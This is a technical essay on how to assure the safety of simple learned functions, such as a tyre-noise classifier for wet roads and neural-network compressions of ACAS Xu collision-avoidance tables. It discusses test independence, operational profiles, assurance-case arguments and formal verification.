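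A team that tested only on a few short stretches of road could conclude that almost any classifier works. In the data, a straight line in a plot of the main features separates wet from dry within a ten-second section of one road, but not over whole trips, where speeds and surfaces change.

### Have newer studies tested more?

Newer studies report higher scores, but few include as many separate journeys as a safety claim would need. The literature on this exact task is small. *Data-driven artificial intelligence applications for tyre-road-noise prediction and road condition monitoring* (Demetgul and Lazarova-Molnar, 2025) lists only three studies that used microphones near the wheel to distinguish dry from wet roads.

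Bahrami, Doraisamy and colleagues, in *CNN architectures for road surface wetness classification from acoustic signals*, reached an accuracy of 96.36 per cent with recordings from two cars in city traffic, which still means about one wrong answer in 27. *SmartRSD* (2024) combines a camera with a microphone to recognise dry, wet and snowy roads. Its 75 minutes of sound are less than the MIT team collected, but they span a year and several locations, so they may contain more independent information than the recordings from the longer MIT trips.

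*Embedded Acoustic Intelligence for Automotive Systems* (Rajagopal, Winzell and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Volvo that used a microphone at the wheel to recognise types of road surface, a related but different task. The team recorded one car at 40 to 90 km/h on the company's proving ground and calls for larger data sets with more surfaces, weather conditions and vehicles.

Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), at the tyre maker Goodyear, used far more data in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* but still had the problem of independence. They had about 30 hours of driving, mostly on public roads. Their models use wheel speeds, accelerations and similar signals instead of sound, and separate dry or damp roads from snow and ice. They left out wet roads, partly because they could not measure the depth of the water.

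One of Hariharan and colleagues' models analyses four-second windows, and a new window starts every tenth of a second, so neighbouring windows share 97.5 per cent of their data. The researchers divided the windows, not the journeys, into 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for validation and testing. If they assigned the windows at random, a test window had a 91 per cent chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A model can do well on such a test partly by memorising its training data.

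The model missed 8 per cent of the snow and ice windows in this test, even under favourable conditions. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that data may have leaked between the training and test sets. They also tried their models on whole drives left out of training, but only inspected those results by eye. They conclude that the models need more varied tests before anyone uses them for safety.

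A classifier can score well in tests and still work unreliably on a real road. For a project, students at the University of Turku distinguished six road surfaces with over 90 per cent accuracy, using sound from nine recording sessions over six months. Their prototype worked inconsistently when they tried it out, and they suspect that they had too little data.

### What if the tester is unsure about independence?

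A tester will rarely know how strongly test results depend on each other. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considers independence a reasonable assumption when a system rarely acts and its state and surroundings effectively reset in between. These conditions may hold for an emergency shutdown system, but not for a classifier that continuously processes sound from the same tyres on the same wet road.

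Even a modest doubt about whether trials are independent can matter a great deal. In a simplified example, the tester is fairly sure that they are, but allows a small probability that they all succeed or fail together, in which case the whole test provides only as much evidence as a single trial. The table shows how many failure-free trials the tester needs, given this doubt, to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

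| Probability that all trials succeed or fail together | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 3,207 |
| 4% | 4,559 |
| 10% | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the definition of confidence. If the trials all succeed or all fail together, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes 99.9 per cent of the time, however long the test is. If there is a 10 per cent probability that the trials are linked in this way, the classifier's overall chance of passing can never fall below about 10 per cent, and the tester needs it to be no more than 5 per cent. More trials of the same kind won't help. The tester has to reduce the probability that the trials are linked, for instance by using different cars and tyres in different regions.

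*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops the idea in a more general form called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as how likely the tests are to be dependent. The method then calculates the confidence under the least favourable complete set of beliefs consistent with these. Assuming independence makes almost no difference to the result in some cases, but makes the claim dangerously optimistic in others.

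Surprisingly, the analysis also shows that a test without failures can give less confidence than a test with some. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes is consistent with both a reliable system and one whose results are perfectly correlated. A failure followed by successes rules out perfect correlation.

### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

The conditions in a structured test rarely occur in the same proportions as on the road, so the error rate in the test is not the error rate in service. An operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, can correct for this. The following numbers are invented.

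| Condition | Share of driving on roads that are not dry | False dry in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standing water | 20% | 0.01% |
| Damp road, good tyres | 70% | 0.1% |
| Damp road, worn tyres | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying each error rate by its share and adding the results gives 0.27 per cent. A test with equal numbers of recordings from each condition would show 0.70 per cent, and a test mainly in standing water would show a far lower rate than either. If the manufacturer later learns that worn tyres account for 20 per cent of this driving and good tyres for 60, it can recalculate the rate as 0.46 per cent without another test.

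*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* applies this principle to the very small cells described earlier, and Dong and colleagues extended the method. It has four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells with one correct answer each.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell, by smoothing the distribution of recorded data.
3. Try many random inputs within each cell and count the share that the classifier gets wrong.
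4. Multiply this share by the cell's frequency, and add up the results for all cells.

The third step measures local robustness, which is higher in cells where the classifier gets a smaller share of answers wrong. The result is the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong, with an upper confidence limit.

On the artificial traffic-light data, the estimate was 0.49 per cent. Without the weights it would have been 0.30 per cent, because errors were concentrated near the boundary between red and green, where many of the inputs also lay. The printed confidence limit of 0.4899 per cent may be wrong. It follows from the published formula only if the number that Dong and colleagues list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

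The method rests on seven stated assumptions, two of which would be hard to defend for tyre noise. One is that the recorded data represent actual use. Developers often collect similar amounts of data for every class, as Dong and colleagues point out, but customers encounter some classes more often than others.

The other concerns cells without any recordings, for which nobody knows the correct answer. The method chooses the answer by a vote among the classifier's own outputs, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If an unlisted kind of wet asphalt produced sounds that the classifier consistently labeled as dry, the method would accept "dry" as the correct answer in those cells and count every one of these dangerous errors as a success.

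This may partly explain an odd result in the traffic-light example. The classifier got 1.8 per cent of the separate test points wrong, almost four times the estimated 0.49 per cent. If the test points came from the same operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same quantity, so the two figures should be close. Dong and colleagues interpret the low error rate within the cells as a sign that the model is robust, but some errors may have gone uncounted because the classifier had supplied the answers.

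Dong and colleagues also adapted the method to images, which have too many cells to examine individually. They compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the frequencies in the compressed space and check a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot and a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. They also trained the ground robot's model on manipulated images to make it more robust. A standard measure of detection quality then fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make the robot less reliable overall.

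The third step would be almost trivial for the tyre-noise classifier, because its simple threshold rule lets engineers calculate the answer for most cells without trying random inputs. The rate of false dry is the share of driving on non-dry roads in which the sound falls within the threshold distance of the dry prototype, and engineers can measure it only with recordings from those roads.

The weighting also leaves the problem of independence unsolved, since the method assumes that successive inputs are independent. An operational profile estimated from the six MIT trips would describe those trips very precisely but give little information about next winter's driving. Customers' cars could easily supply a much broader profile, because the second step needs only sounds, without correct answers. But where a damp and a dry road can sound the same, somebody still has to find out which one the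 car was on.

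## Is the assurance case convincing?

Burton and colleagues combined their test results, domain analysis and study of the algorithm in one assurance case, written in GSN. They wanted it to show that the classifier meets its technical requirements, and above all that the limits of its design do not lead to false dry results. The project team used the case mainly to discuss and evaluate its own approach, but also prepared it for outside assessors to use later.

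The team considered the assurance case convincing. Readers have less to judge it by, because the paper describes the claims and the kinds of evidence but almost none of the results.

### The argument from top to bottom

The top requirement is that the classifier must never report dry on a road that is not dry. No classifier with an error rate above zero can meet this literally, so the top claim has to mean that such errors are rare enough. Five claims support it.

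| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The team understands the domain, so the technical requirements are complete | Domain model, expert judgement, anomalies from field tests | No important property is missing from the model |
| The training data cover the critical conditions | Comparison of the recordings with the domain model | The domain model is detailed enough and the labels are correct |
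| The chosen technique is capable of the task | Analysis of the algorithm, inspection of the prototypes, countermeasures against known weaknesses | The countermeasures work in a moving car |
| The trained classifier performs well enough | Error statistics from the test data | The test data resemble real driving |
| The classifier also works in other vehicles and changed surroundings | Not specified; probably simulation with added noise and field tests | Customers' cars differ from the test cars only in ways the team considered |

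The claim about the technique has one branch for the algorithm's strengths, mainly that engineers can understand it and that it is robust to small changes. The other branch lists its weaknesses, with evidence that the countermeasures work. Recording weaknesses is good practice, since an assessor doesn't have to discover them. But Burton and colleagues concede that, because of these weaknesses, the case also needs evidence from the training data and the test results. If a classifier generalises poorly, engineers need recordings from every important kind of road, because they cannot infer from the algorithm how it will handle a kind they left out. The case therefore depends most on its claims about the training data and the test results, and the paper gives no figures for either.

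The choice of statistic also matters for the performance claim. The team used accuracy, confusion matrices (tables that count each combination of true and reported class), precision and recall. Precision for "dry" is the share of dry reports that are correct, and it depends on the mix of roads in the test. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of dry recordings and wrongly reports dry for 1 per cent of the others. In a test with 9,000 dry recordings and 1,000 others, it reports dry 8,110 times and is right 8,100 times, so its precision is 99.9 per cent. With 5,000 of each, its precision falls to 98.9 per cent. Recall for "not dry" (the class-wise accuracy on roads that are not dry) is 99 per cent in both tests, so an assessor should ask for recall.

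At one point, Burton and colleagues describe their validation plan as a way to argue "the absence of unknown triggering events", but field tests cannot prove that no such events exist. A claim that they are rare would be enough, as long as it included a figure for how rare.

### What could an outsider check?

Readers can check much of the reasoning, but not whether the trained classifier is good enough. The geometry of the algorithm follows from published formulas, and the function's design shows why only a false dry is dangerous. However, Burton and colleagues do not publish the classifier's error rates, the amount of data or the distance driven in tests. They also did not investigate deliberately manipulated sounds. They recommend that a qualified third party examine the strength of the arguments, but do not report such an examination.

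In 2023, Burton and Herd described the case as "convincing and comprehensive" in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Burton led the original work, so this isn't an independent verdict, and the later paper adds no test results.

The 2021 paper supports the claim that engineers can construct a structured argument for a simple learned function and find out where the argument needs evidence. Burton and colleagues also word their conclusion as a claim about feasibility. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that this classifier satisfies an ASIL B requirement.

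An assessor who wanted to settle that question would need at least the following:

- the tolerated rate of false dry and the calculation behind it
- the number of false dry results under each road condition, and the number of separate journeys, cars and sets of tyres in each test
- the method by which the team established whether a test road was really dry
- the combinations of conditions that the experts excluded, with their reasons.

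Burton and colleagues mention as a further safeguard that the classifier is part of a chassis control system, which the manufacturer develops and approves under established guidelines. This may catch some dangerous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. But they were evaluating what happens when the limits inside that system are loosened, so an assessor could count only the protection that remains afterwards.

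### Templates for the argument

Engineers can base the structure of a case on an argument pattern, which is a GSN template with placeholders for the details of a particular system. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues published patterns similar to those in the tyre-noise case.

Their main claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context. They attach six items to this claim: the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. Each item has an "assurance claim point", a marker for a separate argument for trusting that item. The argument for the data has to show that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In one of their examples, a component has to recognise medical conditions in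 scans from UK hospitals, so the developers must collect scans from all four models of scanner in use there. The equivalent for tyre noise might be recordings from every type of wheel housing in which the manufacturer plans to install the microphones.

Picardi and colleagues also prefer to have different people build and assess the model. The assessors collect their own data, deliberately look for rare and difficult cases, and withhold these data from the developers until the model is final. The developers log what they changed in each round of training and why. Burton and colleagues do not report separating these roles. Doing so would also keep the team from tuning and testing the classifier on the same recordings.

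The University of York's AMLAS method extends these patterns to a complete procedure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Translate these into requirements that developers can measure on a learned model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
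4. Train the model and record the decisions made on the way.
5. Verify the model independently with data that the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces documents that fill in the placeholders of one pattern, and the engineers may return to an earlier stage if they find problems at a later one.

The second stage shows most clearly what the tyre-noise paper lacks. In a worked example about recognising stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a component to detect the sign correctly in 95 per cent of video frames with a sign within 80 metres, and to report a nonexistent sign in less than 1 per cent of frames. A third requirement covers the sign's position. They then replace all three with a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The developers have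 to show that any model that reaches this score meets the original three requirements. That could be difficult, because very few false detections might offset too many missed signs.

For tyre noise, the same stage would turn "shall not provide the result dry" into something like "reports dry in at most one of 1,000 independent trials on roads that are not dry, at every tread depth from new to the legal minimum". Burton and colleagues say they set thresholds of this kind but do not explain how they derived them from the hazard.

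Engineers can use a pattern to see which questions to answer, but they still have to find the answers themselves. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. They also list several problems that AMLAS leaves open, including how to define precise measures for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

### Where does the doubt lie?

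Burton and Herd give a more systematic way to examine an existing argument. They use an earlier scheme for safety arguments to distinguish three sources of doubt. The context may be wrong, for instance because an assumption about the surroundings does not hold. The evidence may be unreliable or unsuitable, or the claim may not follow from the evidence even when the evidence is good. Their worked example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians, but the scheme also applies to the claim that the tyre-noise training data cover the critical conditions.

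| Place of doubt | Possible problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The domain model treats all asphalt as one material, so full coverage of the model can still leave out porous asphalt | Divide asphalt further and collect more recordings |
| Evidence | Somebody labelled a damp road as dry | Compare a sample of labels with an independent measurement |
| Inference | The data include damp porous asphalt, but the classifier still reports it as dry because one prototype has to represent every dry road | Test each condition separately after training |

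The three problems need different remedies. More recordings of the same roads would fix none of them.

Burton and Herd also grade doubts by how well anyone can measure them, using Dow's four-level scale. The first two levels concern random variation and statistical confidence, which engineers can express in numbers. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant. The fourth concerns whether anyone understands the system and its surroundings well enough to say what would count as relevant, which can only be judged qualitatively. A case deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is low at all four levels.

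Wrong labels cast doubt on the test results, but the engineers can estimate how common they are. Suppose they check 500 labels and find five wrong. The estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. That rate is high when the target for false dry is 1 in 1,000. If 1 per cent of the test recordings labelled "not dry" came from dry roads, a perfect classifier would appear to make ten times as many dangerous errors as the target allows. Labelling a damp road as dry is worse, because a real false dry is then counted as a success.

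An unlisted type of asphalt belongs to the fourth level. Sampling the labels cannot reveal it, and the engineers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the completeness of their list of properties. They can only restrict where the function operates, or collect observations for long enough that they would probably have found any serious omission.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, and the top claim depends on all of them. If the doubts are unrelated, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be between 75 and 95 per cent. Several published methods calculate overall confidence in this way, using more sophisticated mathematics. Burton and Herd point out that all of these methods require reliable values for the individual parts, which rest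 partly on judgement.

*Is Machine Learning Practical for Safety-Relevant Functions?* concludes that a convincing case may be possible if engineers understand either the task and its surroundings or the model's behaviour well, but is inconceivable with current methods if both are highly uncertain. The tyre-noise classifier has a narrow task and a readable model, so engineers can understand both fairly well. It is therefore reasonable to expect that somebody could complete the case if the missing measurements turn out well.

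### From a cause to a failure

The inference is easier to examine if engineers know how a weakness in the classifier would lead to harm. Burton adapted a standard model from safety engineering to describe this process. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, produces an insufficiency in the classifier. A triggering condition turns the insufficiency into a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the wrong output, the system fails.

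For tyre noise, the cause might be a lack of recordings from worn tyres on damp roads, which leaves the dry threshold too wide. A driver with worn tyres then reaches a damp stretch, and one reading comes out as dry. If all the other readings also come out as dry, the chassis receives the wrong answer. Engineers can break this chain by adding recordings, lowering the threshold or adding a sensor that works differently.

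Burton sorts the evidence into four categories according to its place in this chain. The tyre-noise case contains something in each.

| Category | In the tyre-noise case | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of failures | Structured tests and field tests | The failure rate |
| Study of weaknesses in the model | Analysis of the decision space, simulated noise | How much each weakness adds to the failure rate |
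| Measures during operation | Agreement among several readings, invalid output for ambiguous sounds | The share of wrong readings that these measures catch |
| Measures during design | Choice of algorithm, selection of training data | How much they reduced the error rate |

Burton says no single category of evidence is normally sufficient. He calls the step from the measurements to the actual failure rate a "leap of faith" and wants the combined evidence to make that step as small as possible.

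The third category shows why Burton requires a separate argument for each class of error. Suppose single readings are wrong in 1 per cent of cases on roads that are not dry, and the target for the whole system is 0.1 per cent. The measures during operation must then catch 90 per cent of the wrong readings. Suppose half of these come from brief disturbances, of which the system catches 99 per cent, and half from worn tyres, of which it catches only 5 per cent because every microphone picks up the same sound. It then catches 52 per cent, and the remaining failure rate is 0.48 per cent, almost five times the target. A test on new tyres would have included only the disturbances, so the measures would have seemed to work very well.

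### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A more general criticism is that people who write assurance cases start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for support, so they may overlook or play down contrary evidence without meaning to deceive. Most of them also work for the company that wants to sell the product. Burton and colleagues set out to develop a "structured and convincing argument" that the classifier meets its requirements. That is a normal aim, but it does not require anyone to look for a road on which the classifier fails.

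Assurance cases still have some value despite this criticism. Engineers who follow a prescribed list of methods also want the product to pass, and they have fewer occasions to write down their assumptions. It is more practical to ask how a project can make it likely that somebody finds the serious objections.

One way is to record objections in the case itself, as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby do in their approach, Assurance 2.0. They call a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument a defeater. The people writing the case have to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument in response, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The aim is to examine the case so thoroughly that no realistic new information would overturn it.

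For the tyre-noise classifier, a defeater might be "All recordings of worn tyres on damp asphalt come from one make of tyre." The team could refute it with recordings from other makes. If it had none, it could collect some, or use a lower threshold until it had them. If it did nothing, every later assessor would still see the defeater.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to consider how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. One example is the experts' approval of the learned prototypes. Suppose experts approve 95 per cent of sound prototypes but also 80 per cent of faulty ones. If an assessor initially thought a prototype equally likely to be sound or faulty, the experts' approval would raise the probability that it is sound to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. If the experts approved only 10 per cent of faulty prototypes, the probability would rise to 90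 per cent. The approval would look the same in the GSN diagram in both cases.

Recording objections helps only if somebody thinks of them, and the people who wrote the case may not be the best people to do so. Independent review addresses this, but its value depends on what the reviewers receive. If they see only the finished case, they can find gaps in the reasoning but will probably not notice a condition that nobody recorded. They can do more if they have access to the recordings and the classifier, or can drive a test car on a wet road.

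Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that government bodies or accredited third parties check that each safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. A registry would then store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and follow changes. The proposal is mainly meant for generative AI, but a registry could be just as useful for vehicle functions, where manufacturers face similar problems and publish few details.

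### Keeping the case valid after release

Even a sound case can become invalid without any change to the classifier, for instance when a tyre maker introduces a rubber mixture that is unusually quiet on wet roads.

Paterson and colleagues recommend keeping a log of the assumptions about hardware, software and surroundings on which the approval depends. The engineers check the log at the first installation and at every update. Even switching to a software library that stores the model's numbers with less precision means the developers have to repeat the verification tests on the target hardware.

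They also distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it is running, so that the system can switch to a safer mode. In the tyre-noise classifier, it could flag a failed microphone or a speed outside the range of the training data. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that call the requirements into question. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for helping doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During its deployment, an unforeseen hazard emerged. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A better score on the original task would not have solved this problem, so the developers had to go back to the hazard analysis.

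Detecting a false dry is harder because the car cannot check whether the road was dry. The manufacturer could instead look for contradictions, such as a "dry" report when the wipers have been running for several minutes. If 10,000 cars each drove 20 hours a year with the wipers on, they would provide 200,000 hours of such data a year, far more than any test fleet. Some contradictions would be harmless, for example in a tunnel. The method would also miss sand, gravel and roads that are still damp after rain. It could still reveal that one make of tyre causes far more contradictions than the others.

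The manufacturer can test new tyres before it approves them for the car, using the most difficult wet-road cases from the permanent test set. It has less control over what owners fit later. If the assurance case assumes approved tyres, it needs evidence either that owners rarely fit others or that the classifier also handles the common alternatives.

Retraining creates a different problem, because a new version may make fewer errors overall but fail on a road that the old one handled correctly. Burton and Herd therefore require evidence that an improvement in one property does not cause an unacceptable loss in another. Suppose the old classifier wrongly reports dry for ten difficult recordings and the new one for six, but three of the six are new errors. The old evidence for the conditions in those three recordings no longer holds.

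With a single dry prototype, the engineers can sometimes rule out new dangerous errors by calculation. Let *r* be the old threshold, *r′* the new one and *s* the distance between the old and new prototypes. Any sound that the new classifier accepts as dry lies within *r′* of the new prototype, and so within *r′* + *s* of the old one. If

*r′* + *s* ≤ *r*,

the old classifier would have accepted it too. With an old threshold of 2.0 and a prototype that has moved by 0.3, a new threshold of 1.7 or less cannot produce a false dry that the old version would have avoided. The features must stay the same, and the condition has to hold in every driving context, since the polynomial moves the prototype. The price is that the new classifier can't recognise any additional dry roads. If the engineers want it to do so, they need new evidence for the sounds that only the new version accepts.

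This assumes that the classifier changes only when the manufacturer releases an update. A component that keeps learning while customers drive could change after every journey, but Picardi and colleagues do not currently expect such learning in safety-critical systems.

When field data contradict the case, Burton and Herd expect the manufacturer to withdraw the function or restrict its use until it can rebuild the argument. This would be expensive for many products, but with the tyre-noise classifier, the manufacturer could return to the tight limits of the QM version, and drivers could keep using the car.

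## Have other simple learned functions been assured?

The tyre-noise classifier is hard to assure partly because nobody can look up the right answer for every sound. Engineers can check other learned functions, called surrogates, against the existing calculation they were trained to imitate. The best-documented surrogate advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Pagetti (2022), presenting the work of a French certification group, called it the "simplest situation" because the correct answer is known.

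### Why a network replaced a table

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and recommend an evasive manoeuvre. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Every second, its horizontal part chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the system's seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers calculated a score for each advisory in each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the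 advisory with the best score.

The table held five scores for each of 120 million combinations of input values. At four bytes per score, it took up 2.4 gigabytes, even after the developers had thinned out the original table by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues judged that a version below 120 megabytes would fit on older aircraft computers. Certifying newer hardware would have been slow and expensive.

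They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2 per cent of the states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table in more than 6 per cent.

A network can copy the table's scores closely and still give the wrong advice. If the table scores a weak left turn at −1.0 and a strong one at −1.1, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The network reproduced 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories with ordinary training and 90 to 94 per cent with the adjusted penalty.

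### Does closer agreement mean fewer collisions?

Julian and colleagues also simulated 1.5 million encounters between aircraft, with sensor noise. The rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.55 per 10,000 encounters using the table and 1.27 using the network. The network did better than the table it imitated, although the two disagreed in some states. They attribute the improvement to the network's smooth transitions between the table's grid points.

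However, the network took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so 45 small networks replaced it. Each handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The first set of small networks had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, a quarter more than the 1.47 of an updated table. Two changes to the training reduced the rate to 1.45. That is about 20 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, a difference that could easily be chance.

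Average agreement with the table is a poor measure of safety because most states are easy. Beyond 10,000 feet, the table's advice is "clear of conflict" in 95 per cent of states, so a network that always gave this answer would score well there. Below 5,000 feet, that is the advice in only 15 per cent of states.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the small networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the correct advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the tables advise a turn. The agreement on turns is far below the 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues reported for their large network. Part of the gap may come from a change in the tables, because the small networks cover nine values of the time to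 loss of vertical separation and Boniol and colleagues' tables have ten. Even so, an engineer could not base a safety claim on the networks alone.

### Proving a property for every input

Simulation covers only the encounters that someone simulates. Software testers usually measure thoroughness by the share of the code that the tests have run, but this doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly every unit takes part in every calculation and a single test can reach 100 per cent.

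Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a given range. A tiny invented network shows how this works. It takes one input *x* between 0 and 3 and calculates

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

Each "max" is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the engineers must show that *y* never exceeds 1.

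A quick method bounds each unit separately: the first is at most 3 and the second is at least 0, so *y* is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the property holds. An exact method treats the cases where each unit is on or off separately. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit gives zero and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, *y* is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. So the property holds for every input, including those that nobody tested.

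The number of possible cases doubles with each additional unit. The small ACAS Xu networks that researchers usually verify have 300 units, which could be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that can still check these networks, which are about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. The tool searches for an input that would violate a required property, for instance that the network always issues an alert when another aircraft is close. Any such input gives engineers a concrete counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

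Katz and colleagues' ten properties became a standard test for verification tools, but Boniol and colleagues point out that the original proofs covered only some of the 45 networks. They checked the same properties on the complete tables and found that four of the ten failed in at least one. These failures don't necessarily contradict the original proofs, because they may occur in states that those networks don't handle. But engineers would need to decide what to do when a sensible-looking property conflicts with the reference table, since either the property is wrong or the table has a flaw that a perfect copy would reproduce.

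The ten properties also leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, so a network could satisfy all of them and still recommend the wrong turn in a situation they do not cover.

### Falling back on the table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the whole table as the requirement. They kept the table's entries for every region where they could not prove that the network behaves like the table. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation lies in such a region. If it does, the system uses the stored entries. Otherwise, it uses the network.

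To find the regions, they divided the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. A full division has about 37 million boxes, but they fixed both aircraft speeds and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions (distance, bearing and relative heading). For each box, they tried to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table gives at one of the box's corners. A quick method similar to the one above checked the boxes in about 15 minutes but left some undecided, and exact tools then took two to three days on those.

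In 87 per cent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. The requirement is looser in the other boxes. If one corner has strong left and another has strong right, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even next to the corner where the table has the opposite. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee that the network matches the table close to the boundaries between advisories.

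*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison for two simplified, openly available systems: HCAS, which recommends turns, and VCAS, which recommends climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on every grid point, compared the results with the table, and stored the correct advisory wherever the two differed. They trained and tested on the same complete set of states. That would be a serious mistake with the tyre-noise recordings, but here there are no unseen grid points on which the networks could do worse.

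### Why the network's accuracy no longer matters for safety

Let *T*(*x*) be the table's advisory for a state *x*, let *N*(*x*) be the network's, and let *D* be the set of grid points at which they differ. The combined system works as follows:

- If *x* is in *D*, it returns the stored value *T*(*x*).
- If *x* is not in *D*, it returns *N*(*x*).

In the first case the system reads *T*(*x*) from the table. In the second case *N*(*x*) equals *T*(*x*), since *x* would otherwise be in *D*. The system therefore returns the table's advisory at every grid point. This argument holds whatever the size of *D*, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the network is.

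Accuracy instead affects memory use. VCAS has about 36.5 million grid points, and each stored exception takes roughly 280 bytes in Christensen and colleagues' implementation. The middle row of the following table is their result, and the other two use the same figures for invented networks. One MiB is about 5 per cent more than a megabyte.

| Grid points where the network is right | Exceptions to store | Memory for exceptions | Grid points where the combined system is wrong |
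|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 36,000 | 10 MiB | 0 |
| 97.8% | 814,000 | 221 MiB | 0 |
| 50% | 18 million | 4,900 MiB | 0 |

For HCAS, the networks were correct at 99.65 per cent of the grid points, and the networks and exceptions together took up less than 5 MiB. Both systems responded in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, against a limit of one second.

The safety claim also depends on a complete list of exceptions and a working check module. These are conventional data and software, so established methods apply to them. The network must also produce the same outputs in the aircraft as it did during the comparison. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the training environment and the aircraft's computer can introduce subtle discrepancies. If two advisories have nearly equal scores,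 a rounding difference could change the choice. The simplest precaution is to repeat the comparison on the target computer.

The argument doesn't carry over to the tyre-noise classifier, because no table gives the correct answer for every combination of features.

### What agreement with the table leaves open

A perfect copy has all the table's weaknesses. In Julian and colleagues' simulation, a system that matched their updated table exactly would still have had about 1,470 near collisions in 10 million encounters. Damour and colleagues start from the authorities' recognition of the standardised tables, but their assurance case also records the objection that standardised data may not be sufficient evidence. They responded with simulations that compare how the two designs behave in flight.

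Real encounters also fall between the grid points. Christensen and colleagues round each encounter to the nearest grid point, and their guarantee applies only after rounding. HCAS has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 30,000 feet away can be about 2,400 feet to the side of the position that the system uses. The effect of this rounding on safety needs separate evidence. Damour and colleagues avoid the problem by proving their looser property for all points in a box.

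A third limitation is that a guarantee about single advisories doesn't cover uses that need the scores behind them. Christensen and colleagues' final networks learn only which advisory is best, because this produced far fewer exceptions. But ACAS Xu needs the scores when its sensor readings are uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two situations are equally likely. In the first, a left turn scores −1 and a right turn −2. In the second, a left turn scores −20 and a right turn −3. The left turn averages −10.5 and the right turn −2.5, so the system should turn right. The best advisories alone wouldn't settle the choice, because they are left in the first situation and right in the second. Julian and colleagues also combine scores when several other aircraft are nearby.

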